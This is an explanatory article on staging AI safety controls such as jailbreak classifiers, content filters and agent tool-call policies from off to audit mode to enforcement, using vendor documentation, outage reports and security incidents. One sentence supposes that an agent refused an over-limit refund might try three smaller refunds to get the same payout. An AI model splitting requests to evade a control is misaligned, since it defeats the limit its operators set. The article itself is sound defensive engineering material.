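# Rolling out AI safety controls: off by default, then audit mode, then enforcement

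## The three states of a safety control: off, audit mode and enforcement

An AI safety control is a mechanism outside a model's training that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and can stop them. It has three states. When it is off, its code is in the released software but does not run. In audit mode, it evaluates real traffic and records what it would have done, but changes nothing. Under enforcement, it acts on the result, usually by blocking the request, though it may mask part of the text, send the request elsewhere or ask a person. Makers commonly advise customers to run a new control in audit mode before letting it block anything. Promotion is the step from audit mode to enforcement, and demotion is the step back.

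A staged release depends on being able to switch a safety control from one state to another, which is possible when the control is separate from the model. If a model learned in training to refuse certain questions, nobody can set it to answer everything while logging the refusals it would have given.

### What counts as a safety control

The most familiar kind of safety control is the filter. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The main ones grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and customers can choose, within limits, the level at which blocking starts. Another, optional classifier labels each prompt as a jailbreak or not. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to break the rules it was trained or told to follow.

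Filters are not enough for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as a program that sends email or pays out money. Their actions can do harm even when the text looks harmless, so they also need rules on tool calls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a product called Policy in AgentCore for writing these rules. It left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules and allows or refuses it. The rules are kept outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent.

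A permission check can also depend on where the agent's information came from. In one Microsoft design, every piece of data an agent takes in carries a label for how far to trust it and who may read it, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a human. A separate Microsoft specification adds checks at other points, for example on a tool's output before it goes back to the model.

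Sandboxes confine a program to the resources it needs, whatever instructions it receives. An older, closely related example is Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a version of the Linux operating system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed with several partners. It limits each program to the minimum privilege its job requires, so a program under an attacker's control can do less damage, according to the NSA's *Security-Enhanced Linux Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

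### One refund in each state

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with a single rule that permits refunds under $1,000. It then sends two requests, one for $500 and one for $2,000, which is over the limit.

With the control off, the gateway has no rules to apply and passes the request to the refund tool. The customer gets $2,000, the agent gets a success message, and the log shows an ordinary successful call. If the company has a $1,000 limit, it exists only in a handbook or the agent's written instructions, and no record marks this refund as a breach.

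Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, ran the same two requests in audit mode while the product was still in preview, using a test script in place of the agent. The $2,000 refund went through, and the script received a message that the tool had processed it successfully. In the ordinary gateway log, the entries for the two refunds differed only in the amounts. The verdict appeared only in the trace, a step-by-step record of a single request that the operator has to turn on separately. The trace showed the decision "DENY" for the $2,000 request and gave the reason that no policy had determined the outcome. AgentCore denies any request that no rule permits, and the only rule permits smaller refunds.

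Under enforcement, the gateway refuses the call, so the tool never runs and no money moves. Kanno shows the resulting log entry, which has the severity "ERROR" and begins "Tool Execution Denied". The agent receives a refusal instead of a confirmation, and what the customer reads depends on what the agent does next. It might apologise or pass the case to a member of staff. It might also try three smaller refunds, each of which the rule would permit. Audit mode cannot show how the agent responds to a refusal, because the agent never receives one.

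AgentCore has this switch at two levels. Kanno set the whole policy engine to log only, which stops every rule in it from blocking. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting for a single rule, which leaves the others enforcing while the new one only records. The engine's setting takes precedence, so someone who changes it by mistake when trying to audit one new rule turns off enforcement for all the old ones.

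### Right and wrong verdicts

A false positive is a legitimate request or action that the control flags. For example, a filter on a clinic's chatbot might flag a parent's question about whether vaccines cause autism. The refund rule may also produce a false positive. It permits amounts "less than" $1,000, so if the company meant "up to $1,000", the rule wrongly denies a refund of exactly $1,000. AWS defines false positives for its web firewall as traffic that a rule blocks when the customer did not expect it to. Audit mode blocks nothing, so its definition has to be based on flagging. A false negative is a harmful request or action that the control misses.

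The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the control flags, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a jailbreak classifier checks 10,000 prompts in a day, 20 of which are real jailbreak attempts. It flags 100 prompts, including 15 of the real attempts, so its flag rate is 1%, with 85 false positives and 5 false negatives. A better classifier might also flag 100 prompts but catch all 20 attempts, and it would have the same flag rate. A team can calculate the flag rate by counting flags in the log. To find the false positives, someone has to judge the flagged prompts, and the false negatives are among the 9,900 prompts that the classifier didn't flag.

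Many classifiers return a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a request is flagged. AWS gives the example of a violence filter that acts on confidence scores above 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

AgentCore counts flags separately from decision flips, which are requests whose outcome would have been different if the audited rule had been enforced. When an older rule already blocks a request, a new audited rule that also matches it adds a flag but no flip, because the request would have been blocked anyway.

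### When the control itself breaks

A control can also crash or time out. It fails open if traffic then goes through unchecked, and fails closed if traffic stops. Azure's filter fails open, according to Microsoft's online documentation as of late 2025. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without it and the response includes an error note. An application that does not look for the note will treat the unchecked answer like any other.

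The recommended configuration of ModSecurity, a firewall for websites, takes the other course. It advises rejecting a request in blocking mode if the firewall fails to process its body. The firewall also rejects requests that exceed the size limit in blocking mode, but in audit mode, called "DetectionOnly", it processes as much of them as it can, to limit disruption during a first deployment. Audit mode more or less requires this, because a control that stopped traffic whenever it failed would change the traffic it was only supposed to observe. AWS likewise promises that failing to finish evaluating a log-only rule never affects the decision on a request.

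### Two meanings of "off by default"

A control is off by default when it is included in the released software but does not run until someone switches it on. The vendor may intend to turn it on later or may leave the choice to each customer permanently.

Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview* describes some rules that start in audit mode and others that start off. (A WAF, or web application firewall, inspects requests to a website and filters them.) New rules only log for their first week, then change to their intended action on the next release day unless the customer has intervened. Cloudflare also ships some rules disabled, with no activation date. It can use them to test impact and performance, and customers can activate them whenever they want the protection.

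A customer who does nothing ends up with an enforcing rule under the weekly cycle, but stays without the rule if it starts disabled. In some AI products, the control blocks from the start and the customer has to act to relax it. For example, a customer who wants Azure's main filters to report without blocking needs Microsoft's approval. The starting state varies by product, so customers can't tell what it is from the word "available" in an announcement.

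### What products call audit mode

Vendors have no shared name for audit mode. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a "detect mode" for Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter for prompts and answers. Users turn it on by setting the action to "NONE", according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* defines the two modes of AgentCore's policy engine. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* covers the use of Model Armor, Google's equivalent filter, with Gemini models. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes the modes of Azure's optional classifiers.

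| Product | Name for audit mode | Name for enforcement | Where the verdict appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Detect mode (action "NONE") | Block or mask | Trace in the response |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy | LOG_ONLY | ENFORCE (engine), ACTIVE (single rule) | Operator's traces and metrics |
| Google Model Armor | Inspect only | Inspect and block violations | Cloud logs, if the customer turns them on |
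| Azure optional classifiers | Annotate mode | Filter mode | Response to the application, as "detected" true and "filtered" false |

The last column matters in practice because AgentCore keeps log-only verdicts out of the caller's response, while Azure and Bedrock Guardrails return theirs to the application that made the request. With either of those two, a developer can write code that withholds an answer whenever "detected" is true. The control is then enforcing in effect, even though it is still set to "annotate".

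Some log modes also run different rules from the ones that will later block. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes a product that screens prompts to AI applications. Its log mode runs three fixed rules, for personal data, unsafe topics and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads), and stores the full prompt in encrypted form. Customers then use what they find to write their own production rules with score thresholds, which the fixed rules lack. The logs help them choose a threshold, but a low flag count in log mode is weak evidence about how a rule written later will behave.

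### Where the practice comes from

Operating systems had all three states long before AI products did. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (Loscocco and Smalley, 2000) presented the work that became SELinux. Early SELinux releases had an optional permissive mode that, in the NSA's words, "audits but does not enforce" the access rules. The developers used it to find out which permissions a working system needs, and they expected new users to start there because the example policy was incomplete. They advised building the system without this option for operational use, but later distributions kept it. Oracle's *Setting SELinux Modes* lists disabled, permissive and enforcing modes, which correspond closely to off, audit mode and enforcement. For systems that previously had SELinux off, Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes*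 recommends switching to permissive mode, rebooting, checking for denials, and enforcing if there are none, because going straight to enforcement can leave a machine unable to boot.

Browsers and web firewalls also have audit modes. A Content Security Policy tells browsers which scripts and other content a site's pages may load. In May 2010 Mozilla documented a report-only version as a "what if" scenario, in which a site could measure how much a policy would break. A site could also enforce one policy while testing its replacement, much as AgentCore now allows for single rules. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, the modern form has no effect unless the site names an address to receive the reports. Among firewalls, an older Cloudflare setting called "Simulate" let a request through and logged it, and AWS tells its customers to test rules in a staging environment,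 then in "count" mode on production traffic.

Red Hat's test for moving to enforcement, that there are no denials, does not carry over to AI classifiers. The test works only if nobody is attacking the machine, so that every denial is a false positive and someone can fix the policy until the denials stop. A jailbreak classifier on a public chatbot receives real attacks along with ordinary questions, so its flag count should not fall to zero. If it did, the classifier would probably have stopped working.

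## Does the sequence separate wrong decisions from outages?

Switching on a new safety control carries a correctness risk, that the control reaches wrong verdicts, and an availability risk, that running or enforcing it stops legitimate work or takes the service down. AWS cites both when it recommends starting in audit mode "to avoid unintended denials or adversely affecting production traffic". The main argument for going from off to audit mode to enforcement is that a team meets the two risks at different times and can tell them apart. This works well for wrong verdicts but much less well for outages, because a control can take a service down in any of its three states.

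### The argument step by step

Suppose a company enforces a new jailbreak classifier as soon as it is released, and users complain that the chatbot has stopped answering them. The classifier may be flagging innocent prompts, its servers may be short of capacity, or the release may contain an unrelated bug. Each problem needs a different fix, and the team has to find the cause while users wait.

In a staged release, the company first ships the classifier switched off. No request reaches the new code, so the service should behave as before, and any new fault probably comes from something else in the release. The company then turns on audit mode, in which the classifier checks real prompts but its mistakes go into a log instead of reaching users, so the team can correct them without hurry. When the company turns on enforcement, the team already knows what the verdicts look like, and the only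 change is that the service acts on them. If trouble starts in the next few minutes, the team can look there first and return to audit mode by changing one setting.

This argument assumes that idle code is harmless, that evaluating a request doesn't affect the user, and that blocking causes few unexpected problems once the control's decisions are correct. A 2025 Google Cloud outage is relevant to the first assumption, and a 2019 Cloudflare outage is relevant to the second. Neither involved an AI control, but in both cases the faulty component checked requests before they went through, as a safety control does.

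### Google Cloud, June 2025: a check that had never run

Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to the company's programming interfaces (APIs) is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reprints Google's report on how Service Control failed.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature for extra quota checks and released the new version region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and followed a null pointer, which is a reference to data that isn't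 there. The code had no error handling for this, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The feature had what Google calls a "red-button", a switch that turns off that part of the code. They finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were among the companies with disruptions, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

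Google's own diagnosis supports releasing code switched off. The new feature had no feature flag, a setting that turns a code path on or off without a new release. Google normally uses flags to enable a feature one region and one project at a time, starting with internal projects. It concluded that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging", and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are "disabled by default".

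That conclusion depends on which policies the staging tests would have included. Turning on a flag makes the new code available, but this code ran only when a policy used it, and it crashed only when the policy had blank fields. If a team had turned on the flag and tried only well-formed policies, it would probably have seen nothing wrong. A flag would have helped more reliably on 12 June, because if it had still been off in most regions, the blank fields would have crashed Service Control only in the regions where it was on.

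The quota feature was in effect off by default, though by accident, and did nothing in production for up to two weeks. The careful regional rollout therefore showed only that the code was harmless while idle. A safety control that ships switched off has the same problem. After six months, nobody has tested it in production, and the software around it has probably changed since its developers last ran it, even though it may look like an established part of the product.

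The remedy is to test the dormant code before customers depend on it, including with bad inputs. For an AI control, these might be an empty policy, a missing threshold, a prompt far longer than usual or a classifier that returns no score. Google also promised to improve error handling, make Service Control fail open, and copy policy data around the world gradually, with time to notice a problem. Gradual copying matters for AI controls because new data can activate dormant code. A team that releases its filter's code gradually can still break every region at once if it sends a new rule file everywhere within seconds.

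### Cloudflare, July 2019: an outage in audit mode

At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer deployed a small change to the company's firewall rules. The new rule looked for cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an attacker's code in visitors' browsers through a website. It was meant to run in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's audit mode at the time. The first alarm went off three minutes later. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), written by the company's chief technology officer at the time, reports that the rule had exhausted the processors that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's network worldwide. Visitors to its customers' websites got error pages, and at one point a colleague told Graham-Cumming that 80% of traffic was gone. The outage lasted 27 minutes, even though the rule's verdict blocked no requests.

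The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Part of the pattern amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching engine first lets the first "anything" take up the whole text. That leaves no equals sign to match, so the engine backtracks, giving back one character at a time and trying the possible ways to divide the text. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match "x=x", and 555 when 20 x's follow the equals sign. If the pattern also requires a semicolon at the end, the engine takes 5,353 steps on the longer text before correctly reporting that there is no match. A rule can therefore decide every request correctly and still use more computing power than the service has.

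Cloudflare had tested the rule for correctness but not for runaway processor use. Its test suite sent the firewall a huge collection of requests, some that it should block and some that it should allow, and the rule passed. Cloudflare used simulate mode for the same purpose, to measure false positives and false negatives. Engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier, while changing the firewall to use less processor time.

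The change also reached the whole network in seconds. Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, first to its own employees, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to a few test locations, and finally to the rest of the world. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. This rule was not urgent, but the procedure still allowed a global release.

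Ending the outage also weakened customers' security. Engineers shut off the entire managed firewall at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. They switched it back on at 14:52, once they were sure of the cause. Because of one rule that was still on trial, customers went 45 minutes without any of the firewall's established rules, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a blog analysis of the outage, points out that the simulated rules ran on the same machines as the enforced ones. This makes a trial realistic, but it also makes the trial a change to the live service. A team could instead send copies of requests to separate machines, where an overload would not hurt customers. The team would still see the rules' verdicts, but it would not learn until enforcement whether the live service can carry the extra work.

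Most of Cloudflare's remedies apply to AI controls with little change. The company restored the processor limit, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns and set out to measure the performance of every rule in its test suite. It also planned to adopt a pattern-matching engine with a guaranteed limit on running time, and to release rules in stages except during active attacks. For a classifier, the equivalents are a load test before audit mode, a hard limit on the time and computing power each check may use, and a rollout that starts with a small share of traffic. Cloudflare needed gradual exposure even for a rule that could only log, although teams often think of it as a precaution for enforcement.

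### Evaluation costs more when the control is an AI model

Checking a prompt with an AI model takes processor time and adds delay, whether or not anyone acts on the verdict. How much depends heavily on how the control works. Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares a guardrail of this kind, ARBITER, with one that answers directly, using the same 500 prompts and a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt and the direct version took 0.067. Throughput was about 1.5 prompts a second for ARBITER and 15 for the direct version. At those rates, a service that receives 150 prompts a second would need about 100 such processors for ARBITER and 10 for the direct version, starting on the first day of a full audit. Limiting the reasoning can reduce the delay. In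 earlier work that the paper cites, a limit of one sentence cut the added delay from 171% to 35%.

Audit mode can delay responses to users too, because the gateway evaluates every rule, including the log-only ones, before it responds. AWS states that a log-only rule can never change what callers experience, but this guarantee covers only the decision, not how long it takes. AWS also counts requests whose log-only evaluation was incomplete and suggests an alarm if the count stays high. That alarm is worth setting because incomplete evaluation may be an early sign that a control cannot keep up.

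Speed also affects which verdicts a company can afford. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a control at Uber that checks requests to the company's AI agents and the agents' answers. It started in audit mode, which they call shadow mode. Under enforcement, the agent cannot start until the request has passed, and the user sees nothing until the answer has passed, so the delay comes twice. Uber wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds, and the team compared several models for the job:

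| Model | Median delay | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The slowest of these models missed half as many attacks as the one Uber chose, but the time limit ruled it out. Besides being faster, the chosen model turned away slightly fewer legitimate requests. A team can test correctness and availability at different times, but it has to trade one against the other when it picks a model.

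An AI safety control has already caused an outage by running short of capacity. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of the safety filtering service behind all its Gemini models, and for certain requests the change triggered code paths that reduced the service's capacity (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers of Google's Vertex AI platform received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, and the outage also affected products built on Gemini, such as Google's customer service agents. Google attributed the errors to lost capacity and did not mention wrong decisions by the filter. Its engineers reversed the change and added capacity, and the company promised mandatory checkpoints in future rollouts. Many models had trouble at the same time because they shared the filter. Audit mode would not remove this danger if requests still had to wait for the filter before getting an answer.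 A time limit on each check would remove it, but some requests would then go through unchecked.

### The switch can fail too

A staged release relies on being able to turn a control off when something goes wrong. Google's red button worked in June 2025, and so did Cloudflare's global shutdown in 2019. But the people who needed Cloudflare's switch had trouble reaching it, because the outage had locked them out of their own control panel and some had lost access by rarely using it.

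An off switch caused a later outage at Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December 2025 its engineers turned off an internal tool for testing new firewall rules before release, which had no effect on customers' traffic. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but a later piece of code tried to read their results, which did not exist, and failed. Websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's system and its managed rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The company had used the same switch several times before, but never on this type of rule, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

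Flags can also change by accident. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a configuration change that mistakenly disabled a flag on 19 May 2025, a few weeks before the Service Control outage. The flag controlled how Google's virtual machines reported their state to other parts of the system. The checks that should have slowed the change did not trigger, and customers had trouble creating and deleting machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

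According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and reversal. An emergency off switch is harder to change gradually because it has to work fast. The best remedy is for a team to practice switching each new control off and on again for a small share of traffic while the control is still in audit mode, and to make sure that the people on call can do it when the main systems are down. Cloudflare's experience in December showed that trying the switch on a different control is not enough.

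### What happens for the first time at enforcement

Some failures are both wrong decisions and outages. When a filter wrongly blocks a parent's question to a clinic's chatbot, the verdict is wrong, and for that parent the service is down. If Uber had enforced the smallest model in its comparison, about half of its most frequent legitimate requests would have failed while every server appeared healthy. Audit mode handles this well because it reveals false positives before they block anyone. But an average can hide a serious outage for a few people. A rule that wrongly flags only 0.1% of all traffic may be flagging every request from one customer's nightly job. The team should therefore count false positives for each customer and each kind of task before enforcing a rule.

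Audit mode does not run the code that carries out the verdict, and that code can fail even when the verdict is right. Masking may remove a bracket that the next program needs to read the answer. A request for approval may go to someone who is asleep, leaving the agent waiting all night. Like Google's quota check, this code is dormant until something triggers it, and the remedy is similar. Before promotion, the team can send requests that it knows the control will flag, enforce the verdict for a test account only, and follow each case through to what the user sees. A time limit is useful here too, so that a task ends cleanly if nobody approves it.

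Refusals also increase traffic, because many agents will try again. Suppose a control checks 1,000 requests a second and refuses 2% of them. If each refused agent immediately retries five times, the control has 100 extra requests a second to check, which is 10% more than the audit logs ever recorded. If this slows the control enough for other requests to time out, their senders may retry too, adding still more load.

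The restarting copies of Service Control overloaded Google's database in much the same way. They lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay, so that thousands of programs do not all retry at once. Backoff suits timeouts and other temporary errors, but for a refusal it is better to tell the agent that retrying will not help and to limit its attempts. Enforcing on a small share of traffic first keeps any surge small. The load test before promotion should also include refused agents that retry, since replayed audit-mode traffic contains none.

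## What it costs to leave a control switched off or only logging

Testing a control before it blocks anything takes time, and harm that it could have stopped gets through until the testing ends. People may also believe that the control is already protecting them, ignore its alerts or let it fall out of date. A control that is switched off produces no alerts to ignore, but the other problems still apply. There are examples of all these problems in ordinary computer security.

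### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its computer network with ransomware, a program that makes files unreadable until the victim pays for a key. The HSE's board asked the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and PwC's report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), describes what the antivirus software did in the eight weeks before the encryption.

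On 18 March a staff member opened an infected Excel file sent by email. On 31 March the antivirus on that workstation detected two tools that ransomware groups often use: Cobalt Strike, which lets an attacker control a machine remotely, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords. The antivirus was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands and let them run. The attackers did little more until 7 May, when they reached the HSE's servers. The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on several more over the following days, but the HSE had set it to monitor mode there too. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. on 14 May, 44 days after the first detection.

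Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and radiotherapy stopped for days at five centres. The HSE did not pay the ransom of almost $20 million. The attackers released a decryption key within a week anyway, but the HSE took until 21 September to restore nearly all its applications. Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the HSE spent €37 million in running costs and €14 million in capital on the attack in 2021, and about €4.4 million more in 2022. These figures leave out staff time and the costs of hospitals run by voluntary organisations. The HSE also expected to spend almost €657 million over seven years on better security, but much of that would go towards fixing weaknesses that existed before the attack.

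The monitor setting explains only part of the loss. PwC found high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 kinds of control that work best against such attacks, and warned that antivirus software alone cannot stop a ransomware group. If the antivirus had blocked Mimikatz on 31 March, the attackers could have tried something else. But they relied on well-known tools and made little effort to hide, so blocking would probably have at least slowed them down.

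Two connected organisations did better against the same attackers. At Beaumont Hospital, the antivirus deleted the malicious software on several machines. The Department of Health installed a new security tool the day before the attack, and it stopped the ransomware on most of the department's systems. People at both organisations also acted on warnings. Beaumont, for example, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts. Their success is evidence for blocking and prompt response together, but it doesn't show how much blocking alone would have achieved.

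### Alerts that nobody acts on

In audit mode, a control can prevent harm only if a person reads its alerts and acts on them. The HSE did not notice the server alerts of 7 May until its outside security provider emailed about them on 12 and 13 May. The second email reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The HSE's security team ran scans and asked for servers to be restarted, but did not treat the alerts as an attack. When Beaumont warned that suspicious activity was coming from the HSE, the HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that Beaumont was the source.

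The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise to understand the alerts. PwC judged that a response like Beaumont's or the department's would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. The control produced accurate alerts a week before the encryption, which was the most it could do in audit mode.

The American retailer Target had a similar failure with a new control in 2013. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers. Six months earlier, Target had spent $1.6 million on FireEye, a system that detects malicious software and can delete it automatically. The technology news site BGR reported that the deletion feature was off, apparently because Target's security staff did not yet trust the system.

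According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), FireEye raised alerts on 30 November and again on 2 December, the day the stolen data began to leave Target's network. Nobody responded, and the thieves went on collecting data for two weeks. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted the company.

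The evidence about the deletion feature is second-hand. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), published on a website about data breaches, notes that Bloomberg's report cited two people who had audited FireEye's role. The Senate committee's staff also worked from published reports, so their account does not independently confirm Bloomberg's.

Even so, the case shows why caution about a new control can be harmful. If Target's staff did not trust FireEye enough to let it delete files, they probably did not trust its alerts much either. The Senate staff note that the alert had only a generic name, "malware.binary", and say people may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Staff at Neiman Marcus, another retailer that was breached, reportedly ignored almost 60,000 alarms for that reason.

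The number of flags to review grows with traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of prompts and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag. At 10,000 prompts a day, reviewing every flag takes one person a little over eight hours. At a million, it takes 100 people the same time each. A team with that much traffic can read only a sample, which is enough to estimate how often the control is wrong but leaves most of the real attacks in the log unread.

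### False assurance

The antivirus at another Irish hospital detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. On 10 May 2021 the hospital asked its security provider whether the alerts were a concern. The provider replied that the risk was low because the antivirus had dealt with the threat. The hospital did not investigate, and four days later the ransomware ran on its systems.

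That antivirus did attempt to act. In audit mode the same mistake is easier to make, because the log may record a decision that never took effect, like the "DENY" in Kanno's trace for a refund that went through. Someone who reads such traces without knowing the mode could tell management that the company is stopping oversized refunds.

An organisation can also mislead outsiders with an accurate list of its controls. An assessor certified Target as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before the theft. Target's security software detected the malware used in the theft, and the company's chief financial officer later told the Senate, accurately, that its several layers of protection included malware detection software.

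Sometimes the people who set up a control do not know that it has no effect. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, counted 5,564 pages that tried to set X-Frame-Options in a place where browsers ignore it. X-Frame-Options stops other sites from displaying a page inside their own, which can trick visitors into clicking on something they cannot see. The people who wrote those pages probably believed the protection was working.

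False assurance does the most damage when it leads people to drop other precautions. A manager who hears that an agent has a refund control may let the agent handle payments without human review, which would be reasonable if the control were enforcing. Any list of safety controls should therefore show whether each one is off, only logging, or enforcing.

### How often audit mode becomes permanent

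The best measurements come from email. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain tell receiving mail servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from it. The owner can tell them to refuse such messages ("reject"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or take no action ("none"), and can also give an address for reports of failed checks. "None" with a reporting address is audit mode, a sensible way to start because the owner may have forgotten a legitimate sender, such as a newsletter service. With "none" and no address, DMARC blocks nothing and the owner receives no reports.

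*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans of the 100,000 most popular domains from April to December 2025. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) and *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) cover the top million. The Internet Society (2026) published a scan of 99,300 leading domains by the company Palisade.

| Scan | Date | Domains with a DMARC record | Share not enforcing |
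|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | 1 April 2025 | 54,961 | 51.2% |
| Helme | 13 June 2026 | 398,597 | 51.4% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | 458,467 | 53.1% |
| Internet Society | 14 August 2026 | about 57,700 | 36.0% |

Some of the variation comes from definitions. Länge and colleagues count a domain as unprotected even if only its subdomains have the policy "none", and Berezin counts partial enforcement as no enforcement. The lower figure from August 2026 may also reflect real progress among the most popular domains. Berezin found that the enforcing share in the top million had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

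A single scan cannot show how long a domain has been monitoring, but Länge and colleagues followed the same domains for eight months. At the start, 19,625 domains collected reports but did not enforce. By the end, 1,257 of them had moved to a policy that at least marks forged mail as spam and 968 to full rejection, about 11% in total. If the rest kept moving at the same rate, half of the original group would still be in audit mode after nearly four years.

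Many other owners collect no evidence. In the April 2025 scan, 15.5% of valid records contained neither a policy that protected recipients nor a request for reports. The most common record in Berezin's data contains only the policy "none". About 90,700 domains publish it, or one in five of those with DMARC, counting a version without the final semicolon. Berezin describes these as starter policies that owners copied to satisfy a checklist and never looked at again.

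Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from large senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but all three accept a policy of "none". Domain owners also have little reason to go further, because they suffer if a strict policy blocks their legitimate mail, while a forged message mostly harms the person who receives it. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for his family, commented that he had no time to process the reports and feared that "quarantine" would make his delivery problems worse.

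That fear has some basis. Länge and colleagues saw 185 domains go straight from no record to a policy that marks failures as spam, then back to no record. They suspect the cause was too many false positives. Skipping audit mode can therefore leave a domain with no control at all.

Websites, by contrast, are far more likely to enforce a Content Security Policy than to only report violations. Helme's crawl reached 819,002 sites, of which 170,057 sent an enforcing policy and 9,979 sent a report-only one. The crawl looked only at homepages, so it missed trials on payment or account pages, and it does not show how long each site had been in report-only mode.

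But many enforced policies are weak. *Complex Security Policy* (Roth, Barron and colleagues) traced 10,000 popular domains through the Internet Archive and documented a long struggle to roll these policies out. In Helme's crawl, 46.8% of enforcing policies contained "unsafe-inline", which usually allows any script written into the page to run, including one inserted by an attacker. As Report URI's *Ten years of web security* points out, a site's owner can truthfully claim to have a policy and still be exposed to the attack it was designed to stop. Report URI has an interest here because it sells a service for collecting policy reports, but it gives a plausible reason why owners keep the setting, which is that removing it means knowing every script on every page, and a mistake breaks the site.

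An AI team could do the same by promoting a jailbreak classifier to enforcement with a threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing. The dashboard would show the control as enforcing, but users would get about as much protection as in audit mode. Anyone who requires AI companies to have safety controls therefore needs to ask what each control blocks as well as which mode it is in. An end date for audit mode makes a team less likely to forget a control there, but the team can still enforce a weak one.

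### Decay

The workstation where the HSE attack began had not received new antivirus signatures, the patterns used to recognise known threats, for over a year. Länge and colleagues found 122 domains whose DMARC reports could not arrive because the reporting address was on a domain with no working mail server. Those addresses may have worked when the records were set up.

Neither finding proves that audit mode causes neglect. The HSE had let many of its systems age, and a domain that enforces can also have a reporting address that no longer works. But controls that are off or only logging are likely to decay faster than enforced ones, because nobody's work stops when they fail.

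AWS's refund rule permits refunds only under the refund tool's original name, so if a developer renames the tool, AgentCore's decision on every refund becomes a denial. Under enforcement, every refund fails, and staff complain within the hour. In audit mode, every refund succeeds, but the log fills with false denials that may go unnoticed for months. With the control off, refunds also succeed, but nothing is logged.

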